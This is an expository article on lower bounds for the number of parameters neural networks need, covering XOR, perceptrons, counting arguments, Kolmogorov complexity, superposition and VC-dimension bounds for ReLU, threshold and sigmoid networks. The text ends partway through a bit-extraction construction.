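# Lower bounds on the number of parameters a neural network needs to represent a function

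## The question and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters, W, is the usual measure of the network's size. A parameter lower bound is a theorem that no network below a certain size can do a particular job, such as computing a function exactly, approximating it, or fitting a set of data. An upper bound shows that some network of a given size can do the job. When the two bounds are equal, they give the minimum size exactly. Usually they are far apart, because proving an upper bound takes only one good design, while proving a lower bound requires ruling out every smaller network.

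### What a network is made of

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$ through a fixed function called the activation. The weights and the bias are the adjustable parameters. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if $z > 0$ and 0 otherwise. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$. A sigmoid neuron replaces the threshold's jump with a gradual change from 0 to 1 as $z$ grows. The standard example is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

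A feedforward network arranges neurons in layers, without loops. The neurons in each layer receive the outputs of the layer before, and an output layer computes a final weighted sum. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. Some papers also count the output layer, including *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020), where a network with one hidden layer has L = 2 rather than 1.

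A layer of $n$ neurons, each receiving all $m$ outputs of the previous layer, has $n(m+1)$ parameters. A network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of width $N$ and one output therefore has $N(d+2)+1$ parameters, or 78,601 for a 28-by-28-pixel image ($d = 784$) and 100 hidden neurons. The formula also converts a lower bound on neurons into a lower bound on parameters. Gühring and colleagues count only nonzero weights and biases, which gives a sparsely connected network a smaller parameter count $W$. Each neuron that contributes to the output still has at least one nonzero weight, so $W$ is at least the number of such neurons.

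### The smallest lower bound

The exclusive or, XOR, of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold neuron computed it. The input (0,0) must give 0, so $b \le 0$. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) must give 1, and (1,1) must give 0. Written with zero on the right, the four conditions are

$$-b \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 - b \ge 0.$$

Adding these inequalities cancels everything on the left and leaves $0 > 0$, which is impossible. So no choice of weights can work, however large or precise they are and whatever method is used to find them.

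For the upper bound, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives a construction that works for any function of the number of ones in the input. For XOR, one hidden neuron outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and another outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2$. The first output minus the second is 0, 1 and 0 for inputs with zero, one and two ones, which is XOR, and the output neuron applies a threshold of one half to this difference. The network has 9 parameters, compared with 3 for a single neuron. Two hidden neurons are the minimum. The output of one hidden neuron takes only two values, so the output neuron could only copy, invert or ignore it, and the network could compute only what a single threshold neuron can, which excludes XOR.

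They are the minimum for that wiring. But if the output neuron may also receive $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly, one hidden neuron is enough, because if its output $h$ is 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 otherwise, $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$ equals XOR. That network has 7 parameters. A single neuron can compute XOR by itself if it has an unusual activation that outputs 1 only when $z$ lies between ½ and 1½. Any lower bound therefore depends on which networks are permitted.

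*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) made results of this kind famous. In the book, a perceptron is a set of fixed yes/no tests on the input, followed by one threshold neuron that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the test results exceeds a threshold. Parity is the function that is 1 when an odd number of the $n$ inputs are 1, and XOR is parity with two inputs. If a perceptron computes parity, at least one of its tests must depend on all $n$ inputs.

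Suppose each test depends on at most $k$ inputs. Since the inputs are bits, each test is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. Shuffling the inputs does not change their parity, so the weighted vote, averaged over all orderings of the inputs, still gives the right answer on every input. This average depends only on $t$, the number of ones, and it is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$. But it has to switch sides of the threshold every time $t$ goes up by one, from 0 to $n$, and a polynomial that does so $n$ times has degree at least $n$. So $k \ge n$.

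According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Perceptrons* (2024), the XOR theorem helped to bring on the first "AI winter", the slump of the 1970s. Researchers already knew that networks with a hidden layer could express XOR, but they did not know how to train them. Backpropagation, which adjusts the weights of all layers step by step to reduce the error, later succeeded in training such networks, and this led people to believe that it had refuted Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Minsky objected in an online comment that almost all of the book is about whether any suitable set of coefficients exists, and that a better search method cannot change that. The book's chapter list supports him, since learning comes up only in chapters 11 and 12, as Liu (2023) notes in *Reading Perceptrons*.

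### What the theorems of 1989 leave open

Twenty years after the book, several mathematicians showed that one hidden layer is enough for nearly anything, if it may be as wide as one likes. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube and every error $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a sum

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

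of sigmoid neurons that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point of the cube. Ken-ichi Funahashi reached much the same result independently, and so did Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. ReLU came later, with a theorem of Leshno's that Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, restates: a continuous activation has this universal property exactly when it is not a polynomial.

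The number $N$ comes after $f$ and $\varepsilon$ in the statement, so it may depend on both in any way. Cybenko's proof does not indicate how large $N$ must be. It is a proof by contradiction and does not construct a network. He supposes that some continuous function cannot be approximated to arbitrary accuracy by such sums. A standard theorem of functional analysis then supplies a nonzero signed measure on the cube (a way of assigning positive and negative amounts to its regions) against which every possible neuron integrates to zero. As the weights are scaled up, each sigmoid approaches a step function, so the measure must assign a total of zero to every half-space. Only the zero measure does that, which contradicts the measure being nonzero.

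Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues state that their results do not address how many units are needed for a given accuracy. Gühring and colleagues add that, for all the commonly used activations, the width must grow as the required accuracy increases.

The restriction to commonly used activations matters. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) describes a specially built, discontinuous activation with which $d+1$ hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy, while $d$ neurons are not enough when $d \ge 2$. The weights need more digits as the accuracy increases. The number of neurons a function needs therefore depends on the activation.

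A weak lower bound still holds for every activation. The same paper contains a proof that the first hidden layer needs at least $d$ neurons. The reason is simple when only that layer receives the input. If it has fewer than $d$ neurons, the input can move in some direction without changing any of their weighted sums, so the network's output is constant along that direction. Suppose the target is the squared distance from the centre of the cube. Along any line through the centre, the target rises from 0 to at least ¼, so any constant is off by at least ⅛ somewhere on the line. A fully connected network with 784 inputs therefore needs at least 784 × 785 = 615,440 parameters in its first layer alone to approximate this target with error below ⅛.

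### Which question a bound answers

The question of how large a network must be has several versions, which differ in how closely the network must match its target, whether the target is a single function or a whole class of functions, and whether the network need only exist or must also be found by training. A theorem about one version can be useless for another.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
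| Exact representation: match the function at every input | How many ReLU neurons does it take to return the largest of five numbers, whatever the numbers? |
| Approximation: stay within an error ε | How many to compute $x^2$ between 0 and 1 to within 0.01? |
| Memorisation: match given labels on finitely many inputs | How many parameters to reproduce any labels someone attaches to 50,000 photographs? |
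| Worst function in a class | What size is enough for every yes/no function of 20 bits? |
| One explicit function | What size is enough for the parity of 20 bits? |
| A network that exists | Do any weights let a small network add ten-digit numbers? |
| A network that training finds | Does training on examples arrive at such weights? |

A network that represents a function exactly also approximates it and fits any sample of its values. Lower bounds for approximation or fitting samples therefore also apply to exact representation, but lower bounds for exact representation may not apply to the looser tasks. For example, a ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, so no ReLU network of any size equals $x^2$ on an interval, yet modest ones approximate it very closely. For XOR, the lower bound does extend to approximation, since no single sigmoid neuron can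 have error below ½ on all four inputs. If one did, replacing its sigmoid with a threshold at the level ½ would give a threshold neuron that computes XOR, which is impossible. The bound no longer holds once an error of ½ is allowed, because a neuron with constant output ½ is never off by more than that.

For memorisation, Hornik and colleagues proved that $n$ hidden units can fit any values at $n$ distinct points. As in the XOR recipe, one can project the points onto a line on which they stay distinct, then put a step at each point, as high as the change in value there. For the 50,000 photographs, at 784 pixels each, this takes about 39.3 million parameters, which is only an upper bound on the number needed. The corresponding lower bound depends on the VC dimension of a family of networks, which is the largest number of points on which the family can produce every yes/no labelling.

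Two-bit functions illustrate the difference between a class and a single function. There are 16 yes/no functions of two bits, and a threshold neuron can compute 14 of them, all except XOR and its complement. Someone who knew only these counts would know that a hard function exists, but not which one it is. Many lower bounds likewise prove that a hard function exists without identifying one. Minsky and Papert complained that the perceptron theory of their day could "do little more than count the number of predicates", and that few people had suspected that particular, simple predicates might be out of reach. Their own main example, whether a figure drawn on a grid is all in one piece, was explicit. An explicit function is one that somebody can write down and compute. People with a particular task usually care about an explicit function, and a bound on the worst function in a class does not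 apply to it.

If no network of some size can do a job, no training method will produce one that can. An upper bound shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Gühring and colleagues divide the total error of a trained network into approximation error, which is the shortfall of the best network of the permitted shape; estimation error, which comes from having only a finite sample of data; and training error, which comes from an imperfect search for the weights. Size bounds like those in the table's first five rows concern approximation error alone, so the size that works in practice can be much larger than the size that suffices in theory. Even a guarantee that training will eventually succeed may be of little use. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a perceptron with finitely many settings could find the right one by trying them all, so a learning method matters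 only if it is faster than that.

### Constants and digits

Most bounds use asymptotic notation. For a size $W$ that depends on a problem's size $n$, $W = O(g(n))$ means that $W$ is at most some constant times $g(n)$ once $n$ is large enough, and $W = \Omega(g(n))$ means that $W$ is at least some constant times $g(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. $W = \Theta(g(n))$ means that both hold, generally with different constants.

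Asymptotic notation hides the constant, which matters for a network of a definite size. Minsky and Papert proved one bound with the constant written out. Suppose $n = 4m^3$ bits are divided into $m$ groups of $4m^2$, and a perceptron must decide whether every group contains a 1. Some test in the perceptron must then depend on at least $m = (n/4)^{1/3}$ bits, which is $\Omega(n^{1/3})$. For $n = 4{,}000$ the exact formula gives 10, while the bare cube root gives about 16, which nobody has proved necessary. Dropping the constant can also make a bound look too small. Liu gives the bound for recognising connected figures as $\Omega(n^{1/3})$ too. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares the cube root is about 22, but Minsky and Papert report that on such a grid with its edges joined, the tests must each depend on many hundreds of squares. The constant can make a larger difference when the bound grows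 faster. At $n = 1{,}000$, a bound of $cn^2$ parameters is a million if $c$ is 1 and a thousand if $c$ is 0.001.

A count of parameters also leaves out how many digits each one needs. If each test in a perceptron checks only whether all the bits in some set are 1, and the perceptron's weighted sum must exceed the threshold by a fixed margin, then computing parity requires weights that double with each added input. At 20 inputs, the largest weight is at least $2^{19}$, or 524,288. Minsky and Papert found that storing the weights would sometimes take more room than storing a list of every figure the machine was meant to recognise. A weight's precision, $b$, is the number of bits used to store it, so a network with $W$ parameters occupies $bW$ bits.

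## Counting functions when weights have limited precision

A network with W parameters of b bits each stores bW bits, so its parameters have $2^{bW}$ possible settings. If the wiring and activation are fixed, each setting gives one function, and two settings may well give the same function. The network can therefore compute at most $2^{bW}$ functions.

A yes/no function of n bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. There are therefore $2^{2^n}$ such functions: 256 for three bits, and for 20 bits a number more than 315,000 digits long. If one wiring is to compute all of them, with a different setting for each, it needs at least as many settings as there are functions:

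$$2^{bW} \ge 2^{2^n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W \ge \frac{2^n}{b}.$$

For n = 20 and b = 16 this gives 1,048,576 / 16 = 65,536, so any wiring with fewer than 65,536 sixteen-bit parameters cannot represent some yes/no function of 20 bits. The table of a function's values takes $2^{20}$ bits, or 128 kilobytes, and a network for the worst function takes up at least as much space. At 4 bits per parameter the bound rises to 262,144 parameters, and at 32 bits it falls to 32,768. The theorem bounds the total number of bits, so b must be known to get a bound on the number of parameters.

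The proof doesn't depend on what a neuron computes, so it is very general, but it can't establish results like the one on XOR. The three parameters of a two-input threshold neuron hold 48 bits at b = 16, far more than the 4 bits needed to distinguish all 16 functions of two bits.

### When the wiring is free

The smallest network for a function can have any wiring, so the count has to cover every wiring. We can describe a network by listing its nonzero parameters. Each entry holds the parameter's value and two labels, for the neurons where the connection starts and ends. (A bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.) At most W hidden neurons affect the output, so at most W + 22 things need labels, including the output neuron, the 20 inputs and the constant input.

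A 15-bit label is enough for W up to 32,746. Each entry then takes 16 + 15 + 15 = 46 bits, and 46W must be at least 1,048,576, so W is at least 22,796. Letting the wiring vary reduces the bound to about a third of its value for fixed wiring. For general n the bound is roughly $2^n/(b + 2n)$, because a label never needs much more than n bits.

Claude Shannon made the counting argument for logic circuits, which are built from gates that each apply a simple operation, such as AND or OR, to earlier results. His paper *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) is about finding a circuit, preferably the best one, that meets given operating conditions. According to *Our Adversary*, the opening chapter of Jukna's textbook on Boolean functions (2012), Shannon and John Riordan had already counted formulas, which are circuits where each gate's result can be used only once, in 1942. The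 1949 bound for general circuits is $2^n/n$.

Counting circuits of S gates is similar to counting networks. Each gate takes a few bits for its operation and two labels of about $\log_2 S$ bits each. But this counts each circuit S! times, once for every order in which its gates can be numbered, and correcting for that removes about $\log_2 S$ bits per gate. The remaining total of about $S \log_2 S$ bits must reach $2^n$, so S must be at least about $2^n/n$. More precisely, Merkh and Montúfar (2019) state in *Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks* that almost all functions of n bits need at least $(1-o(1))\,2^n/n$ gates, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. They also report Oleg Lupanov's 1956 result that $(1+o(1))\,2^n/n$ gates are enough for every function, so for circuits the counting bound is right even in its constant. Correcting for order in the same way in the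 list of a network's parameters raises the figure of 22,796 to about 32,000.

### Almost every function is this hard

Removing one of the 65,536 parameters leaves 1,048,560 bits, 16 fewer than the table has, so the network can compute at most one in every $2^{16}$ functions. With 60,000 parameters, it is 88,576 bits short and can compute at most one in every $2^{88{,}576}$ functions. A function chosen by tossing a coin for each input is therefore practically certain to be one that the 60,000-parameter network cannot compute.

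The same thing happens when the network need only come close to its target. Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, considered all networks with at most W nonzero parameters, with any wiring, and let the precision grow slowly with the size, to the order of $(\log_2 W)^2$ bits per parameter. They then drew a smooth function at random, by a particular recipe, and bounded the probability that any of these networks approximates it with error at most ε:

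$$2^{\,C\,W\lceil \log_2(1+W)\rceil^2 \;-\; c\,\varepsilon^{-1/s}}.$$

The first term in the exponent is the number of bits in the network, including those that encode its wiring, and the second is the number needed to describe the function to that accuracy. The constant s depends on how smooth the functions are. If the network has too few bits, the probability drops sharply, regardless of the training procedure used to choose the weights.

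The counting argument doesn't identify a hard function, because it only compares the number of functions with the number of weight settings. Many functions that people want to compute need few parameters. For example, Minsky and Papert's construction computes the parity of 20 bits with 20 hidden threshold neurons and 441 parameters, all of which can be small whole or half numbers. Parity is a symmetric function, meaning that its value depends only on how many inputs are 1, and there are just $2^{21}$ symmetric functions of 20 bits. Counting them shows that a network able to compute every one needs at least 21 bits, or two parameters. Parity depends on all 20 inputs, so any network for it needs at least 20 nonzero weights, which is a stronger bound.

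Almost all Boolean functions of $n$ inputs need circuits with about $2^n/n$ AND, OR and NOT gates. But Jukna wrote in 2012 that nobody could yet prove a lower bound that grows faster than linearly in $n$ for an explicit function. A later section explains why.

### A network as a program

The counting idea still applies to a single function f if we treat a network as a kind of program. The Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the table of f. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

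Now take any network that computes f, and store its list of parameters in a file. A short fixed program can read the file, run the network on every input and print the answers. The file and the program together print the table of f, so they cannot be shorter than K(f):

$$K(f) \;\le\; W\,\bigl(b + 2\lceil\log_2(W+n+2)\rceil\bigr) + c,$$

where c covers the fixed program and a few numbers such as n and b. Suppose K(f) is 1,000,000 and c is 10,000. At 46 bits per entry, the network then has at least 21,522 parameters. If the wiring is so regular that a line of text describes it, the labels are unnecessary, and the bound is about 990,000 / 16 = 61,875.

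The converse is false, because a function with a very short program may need a very large network. Suppose a fixed wiring has 60,000 sixteen-bit parameters, and f is the first truth table on 20 input bits, in alphabetical order, that the wiring cannot produce. A page of code is enough to define f, so K(f) is tiny even though no choice of weights makes the wiring compute f. Nobody could run that code, since it would have to go through $2^{960{,}000}$ settings, but K(f) does not limit the program's running time, whereas the network has to finish in a fixed number of steps.

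The more serious problem is that no algorithm computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to search the truth tables of n-bit functions and print the first one whose complexity is at least $2^n$. Such a table exists because there are $2^{2^n}$ tables but fewer than $2^{2^n}$ programs shorter than $2^n$ bits. But the searching program consists of fixed code and the digits of n, so for large n it is far shorter than $2^n$ bits. No program that short can print the table, which is a contradiction.

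Finding a short program for f shows that K(f) is small, but there is no general way to show that K(f) is large. So although the inequality above holds for every function, it rarely gives a numerical bound for one that people care about. Unlike K(f), one could in principle find the size of the smallest network with b-bit weights by trying every setting of the weights.

### One parameter with enough digits

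All these bounds need a limit on b. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows that without one, a formula with a single adjustable number can reproduce any finite dataset to any accuracy.

For example, the trick can store the three data values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 in a single number α, using two binary digits for each. In binary the values are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10, and joining their digits gives α = 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. Multiplying α by 4 moves the digits two places to the left, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.375, whose first two binary digits are 01, the digits of the second value. Multiplying α by 16 and dropping the whole part gives 0.5, the third value. Every recovered number is within ¼ of the original, and with τ digits per value the error is below $1/2^{\tau}$.

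Dropping the whole part makes the formula jump, and Boué gets rid of the jumps with a sine:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\bigl(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\bigr), \qquad x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Here the digits of an angle encode the data, and the arcsine recovers that angle from α. Multiplying the angle by $2^{x\tau}$ shifts its digits as before, and whole turns have no effect because the sine is periodic. The error is somewhat larger, but stays below $\pi/2^{\tau-1}$, or about 0.025 for τ = 8. With suitable values of α, the formula reproduces drawings of animals, small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

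For 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits, while an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 decimal digits. So the product bW is as large as the counting argument requires, with W = 1 and b = 8,000. A single parameter with 1,048,576 binary digits could store the whole table of any yes/no function of 20 bits.

Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 decimal digits. The formula's predictions beyond the 95th day were random, and he does not claim that such a model has learned anything.

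The formula relies on a sine that can oscillate arbitrarily fast. Threshold and ReLU networks cannot extract digits with so few parameters, and counting sign patterns gives lower bounds for them even when the weights are arbitrary real numbers. In practice, the number of bits per parameter that training uses also matters, and researchers have measured it in language models.

### Computing many features at once

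*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) applies the bit count to a question about trained networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. One team found about twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it had probably missed most of them. Networks seem to have many more features than neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap only slightly. The overlaps do little harm because few features are active at once.

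The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that a layer can represent m′ features in this way with only $O(\log m')$ neurons, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It was not clear whether a network could also compute new features with so few neurons.

In the setting of Adler and Shavit, the input consists of m yes/no features, of which at most two are on. The output consists of m′ features, each the AND of two input features. A task is an ordered list of m′ such pairs, and one architecture has to handle every task, with different parameters for each. Just reordering a fixed set of m′ pairs gives m′! different functions, so for almost all of them the parameters need at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which is $\Omega(m'\log m')$.

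For a million output features, $\log_2(m'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits, or 1.16 million sixteen-bit parameters. If all these parameters were in one layer that connects N neurons to N neurons, N would have to be at least 1,075. In general, with a fixed number of such layers and a fixed precision, the network needs $\Omega(\sqrt{m'\log m'})$ neurons. N neurons can therefore compute at most $O(N^2/\log N)$ features in this sense, far fewer than they can represent.

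A similar bound holds if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, for any ε below one half, but the proof has to change. If the functions in a class differ from each other on only one input, a network with no parameters can be right on all the others. The proof therefore uses only functions that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε is then closer to its target than to any other function in the set, so the target can be recovered from the network, as with an error-correcting code. For m′ outputs there are at least $((1-2\varepsilon)m')!$ such functions. With a million outputs and errors on a tenth of the inputs, the requirement falls only from 18.5 to about 14.5 million bits.

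The inputs are restricted to one for each pair, with exactly the two features of that pair switched on. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses this restriction. If the errors were spread over all possible pairs of inputs and m′ were small, a network that always answered "none" would nearly always be right.

Much of the bound's strength comes from requiring the outputs in a specific order. The 18.5 bits per output are roughly the number needed to specify one position among a million. If the outputs can come in any order, Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound of only $\Omega(m')$ bits for networks that make errors, and only if the task leaves out at least half of all possible pairs. If the task is to compute every pair, there is only one unordered task, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of zero bits.

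Hänni and colleagues constructed a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features with about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the accuracy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares this construction with the lower bound. With a million inputs, $\sqrt{m}$ is 1,000, while the $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ in the lower bound would be about 4.4 million for the 500 billion outputs. The results are consistent because the construction is for one fixed function, while the lower bound is for an architecture that can do any task in a large family. The neuron counts are also not strictly comparable because the two results treat the step that reads off the answers differently.

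Adler and Shavit's construction for their own problem comes close to the lower bound. It uses $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons, $O(m'\log^2 m')$ parameters and a fixed number of layers, and it never makes an error. Each output is the AND of two inputs and is assigned a small random set of neurons. Both inputs feed every neuron in the set with weight 1, and the bias is −1. If both inputs are on, these neurons output 2 − 1 = 1, and if only one is on, they output 0. Sets for different outputs overlap a little, which adds noise. The next layer averages over each set to reduce this noise, and a threshold then removes what is left.

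This works for inputs that take part in at most $m'^{1/4}$ of the ANDs, or about 32 when $m'$ is a million. An input that takes part in more gets its own random set of neurons, and the network reads the AND of two such inputs from the neurons that their sets share. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found the first technique in small networks after ordinary training, so it may matter beyond the proof.

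The neuron count exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$, which is about 4.5 for a million outputs, though both bounds hide constants. In bits, the gap is a factor of $\log m'$, or about 20. This smaller bit count depends on a compact code that stores each parameter in a constant number of bits on average, which the network has to unpack when it runs. With fixed-length numbers, each parameter needs $O(\log\log m')$ bits. The construction is also much less efficient when more features are on. For $v$ active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$, and $v2^v$ is 10,240 for $v = 10$.

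Adler and Shavit also interpret their lower bound as a limit on how far one can compress a model, for instance by removing weights or training a smaller model to imitate it. This holds if the compressed network must still be able to do any task in the family. It does not follow for a trained model, which computes one function, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a much smaller network may compute that function.

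They suggest extending the argument to language models by shuffling the words of the training text. If sufficiently different shufflings always produced models that behave differently on a large share of inputs, the parameters would need on the order of $r\log r$ bits for a text of $r$ words. They do not prove this assumption, and for a fixed architecture it must fail once the text is long enough, because the number of shufflings grows with the length of the text while the number of possible parameter settings stays the same.

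## Fitting arbitrary labels with real-valued weights

A network with real-valued weights has infinitely many possible settings, so counting them gives no lower bound on the number of parameters. But N fixed inputs have only $2^N$ possible yes/no labellings, and for many networks we can count how many of these the weights can produce. If the count is below $2^N$, the network cannot produce every labelling, even with unlimited precision in its weights.

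### Counting sign patterns

We label an input 1 if the network's output is positive and 0 otherwise. If we fix the N inputs and treat the weights as the variables, the outputs $w \cdot x_i + b$ of a single neuron are N polynomials of degree 1 in the weights, and their signs give the labelling.

The count is easiest to see with one variable. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. M such polynomials therefore cut the line into at most MD + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. So the number of patterns grows in proportion to M, although $2^M$ patterns are conceivable. Hugh Warren proved the corresponding theorem for several variables in 1968. In the form that Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use, M polynomials of degree at most D in $W \le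 M$ variables have at most

$$2\left(\frac{2eMD}{W}\right)^{W}$$

sign patterns, where e is about 2.718. The number of polynomials appears only in the base, so for a fixed W the bound grows much more slowly than $2^M$.

For a threshold neuron with two inputs, W is 3 and D is 1. On 20 points the formula gives an upper bound of about 95,000 patterns, so more than 90% of the 1,048,576 labellings are impossible for the neuron. On the four points of XOR the bound is 762, which rules out nothing because there are only 16 labellings. The bound first drops below $2^N$ at 16 points, which proves that the neuron's VC dimension is at most 15, though the true value is 3.

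### One layer at a time

A ReLU network's output is not a polynomial in its weights, because each neuron switches between two formulas. Bartlett and colleagues handle this by dividing the space of weight settings into regions within which each neuron's formula for each of the N inputs stays the same.

They start with the first hidden layer, which has $k_1$ neurons. Each neuron's weighted sum on each input is a polynomial of degree 1, which makes $k_1N$ polynomials, and Warren's theorem limits their sign patterns. Each pattern defines a region. Inside a region it is settled which neurons are on for which inputs, so each neuron's output is either 0 or its weighted sum. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, which gives polynomials of degree 2 in the weights of both layers. Warren's theorem applies again inside each region and splits it further. In general, layer i multiplies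 the number of regions by at most

$$2\left(\frac{2e\,N k_i\, i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of parameters in layers 1 to i. The output layer adds a last factor of the same kind.

If the network can produce every labelling, the product of all these factors must be at least $2^N$. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into a sum, $W_1 + W_2 + \dots$, which is at most $W$ times the number of layers $L$, so $N$ is at most of order $WL\log W$. The factor $L$ appears because a weight in the first layer affects the polynomials of every later layer and so contributes to every term of the sum. Weights near the input therefore raise the bound more than weights near the output.

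Bartlett and colleagues also construct ReLU networks with a VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$. The two bounds agree up to a constant factor unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters. (They count the output layer in L, which changes only the constants.)

### A million labels

A ReLU network can therefore fit every labelling of N points only if $WL\log W$ is at least of order N. For N = 1,000,000 and L = 10, setting the unknown constants to 1 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives $W\log_2 W \ge 100{,}000$, or about 8,000 parameters. This figure is an illustration, not a proven bound. The upper bound in the paper has explicit constants, and for the same N and L it implies that a network with fixed wiring needs more than 3,900 parameters, assuming only that it has no more neurons than parameters.

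With 8,000 parameters, each would have to account for 125 labels, which a 16-bit weight cannot do. The bit-counting bound requires 62,500 parameters at that precision, so it is the stronger of the two bounds here for weights as computers store them.

Both bounds apply to networks that can fit *every* labelling, but real labels are not arbitrary. Suppose we label a million 784-pixel photographs by whether their average brightness is above one half. A single neuron with 785 parameters can fit all the labels, and could still do so with a billion photographs. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" follow a more complicated rule, and no theorem in this section gives a minimum network size for fitting them.

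Researchers sometimes assign labels at random to test how much a network can store. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have learned the same random labels perfectly still differ substantially on images they have not seen. According to *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026), a 2024 result that takes the particular dataset into account can improve on the worst-case network size when the points are conveniently arranged.

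### Threshold and sigmoid neurons

In a threshold network, the signs of a layer's weighted sums determine its outputs, which are all 0 or 1. Once those signs are fixed, the next layer's weighted sums are linear in that layer's own weights and don't depend on earlier ones. Each weight therefore counts in only one layer's part of the bound, and the VC dimension is of order $W\log W$ at any depth. With constants set to 1, fitting a million arbitrary labels takes about 63,000 parameters.

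Sigmoid networks are much harder to analyse because the weights appear inside exponentials. Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre replaced Warren's theorem with results about systems of equations that contain exponentials. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives the resulting bound on the VC dimension as order $W^2k^2$ for k neurons. Since k can be nearly as large as W, this is up to $W^4$, which implies only that fitting a million arbitrary labels takes at least about 32 parameters. Probably no network that small can do it, but the upper and lower bounds for sigmoid-like networks still do not match, as *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) notes. For a sine there is no bound at all, because the family "1 if $\sin(ax) > 0$" has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension, which agrees with Boué's one-parameter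 formula.

Researchers have extended both methods to transformers, the networks behind language models. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) uses Warren's theorem, and the length T of the input text adds a term of order $WL\log T$ to the bound. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) uses Karpinski and Macintyre's method to obtain a bound of order $n^4$ for a fixed transformer on inputs of length n.

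A bound on the VC dimension can also give a lower bound for an explicit function. The selection function takes a table of n bits and an address, and returns the bit stored at that address. Suppose a threshold network with s neurons computes it. A fixed table only adds a constant to each neuron's weighted sum, so changing the table amounts to changing the biases. The $2^n$ tables give every possible labelling of the n addresses, so the network can produce all of these labellings by adjusting only its s biases. This requires $s\log s$ to be at least of order n, so s is at least of order $n/\log n$. Lynch, Musco and Parter (2017), in *Neuro-RAM Unit with Applications to Similarity Testing and Compression in Spiking Neural Networks*, credit this bound to Pascal Koiran and extend the method to neurons that fire at random.

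The same argument is weaker for other activations. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order W times the number of neurons. With s biases and s neurons, selection therefore needs at least about $\sqrt{n}$ neurons, and ReLU networks of that size exist. For sigmoid networks, the argument gives a lower bound of only about $n^{1/4}$ neurons. For a table of a million bits, that is 32 neurons, while the best known network has about $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) raises the lower bound to order $n/\log n$, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

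### Bit extraction

Deep ReLU networks reach the bound by storing many labels in the digits of one weight and using their layers to extract them. In Bartlett and colleagues' construction, each data point is a pair (i, j), with i from 1 to n and j from 1 to m, so there are N = nm points. The input encodes i as a one-hot vector of length n and j as a one-hot vector of length m.

For each i, the network has a weight $a_i$ whose m binary digits are the labels of $(i, 1), \dots, (i, m)$. One neuron in the first layer sums the n input positions that encode i, weighted by $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Only the i-th position is 1, so the neuron outputs $a_i$.

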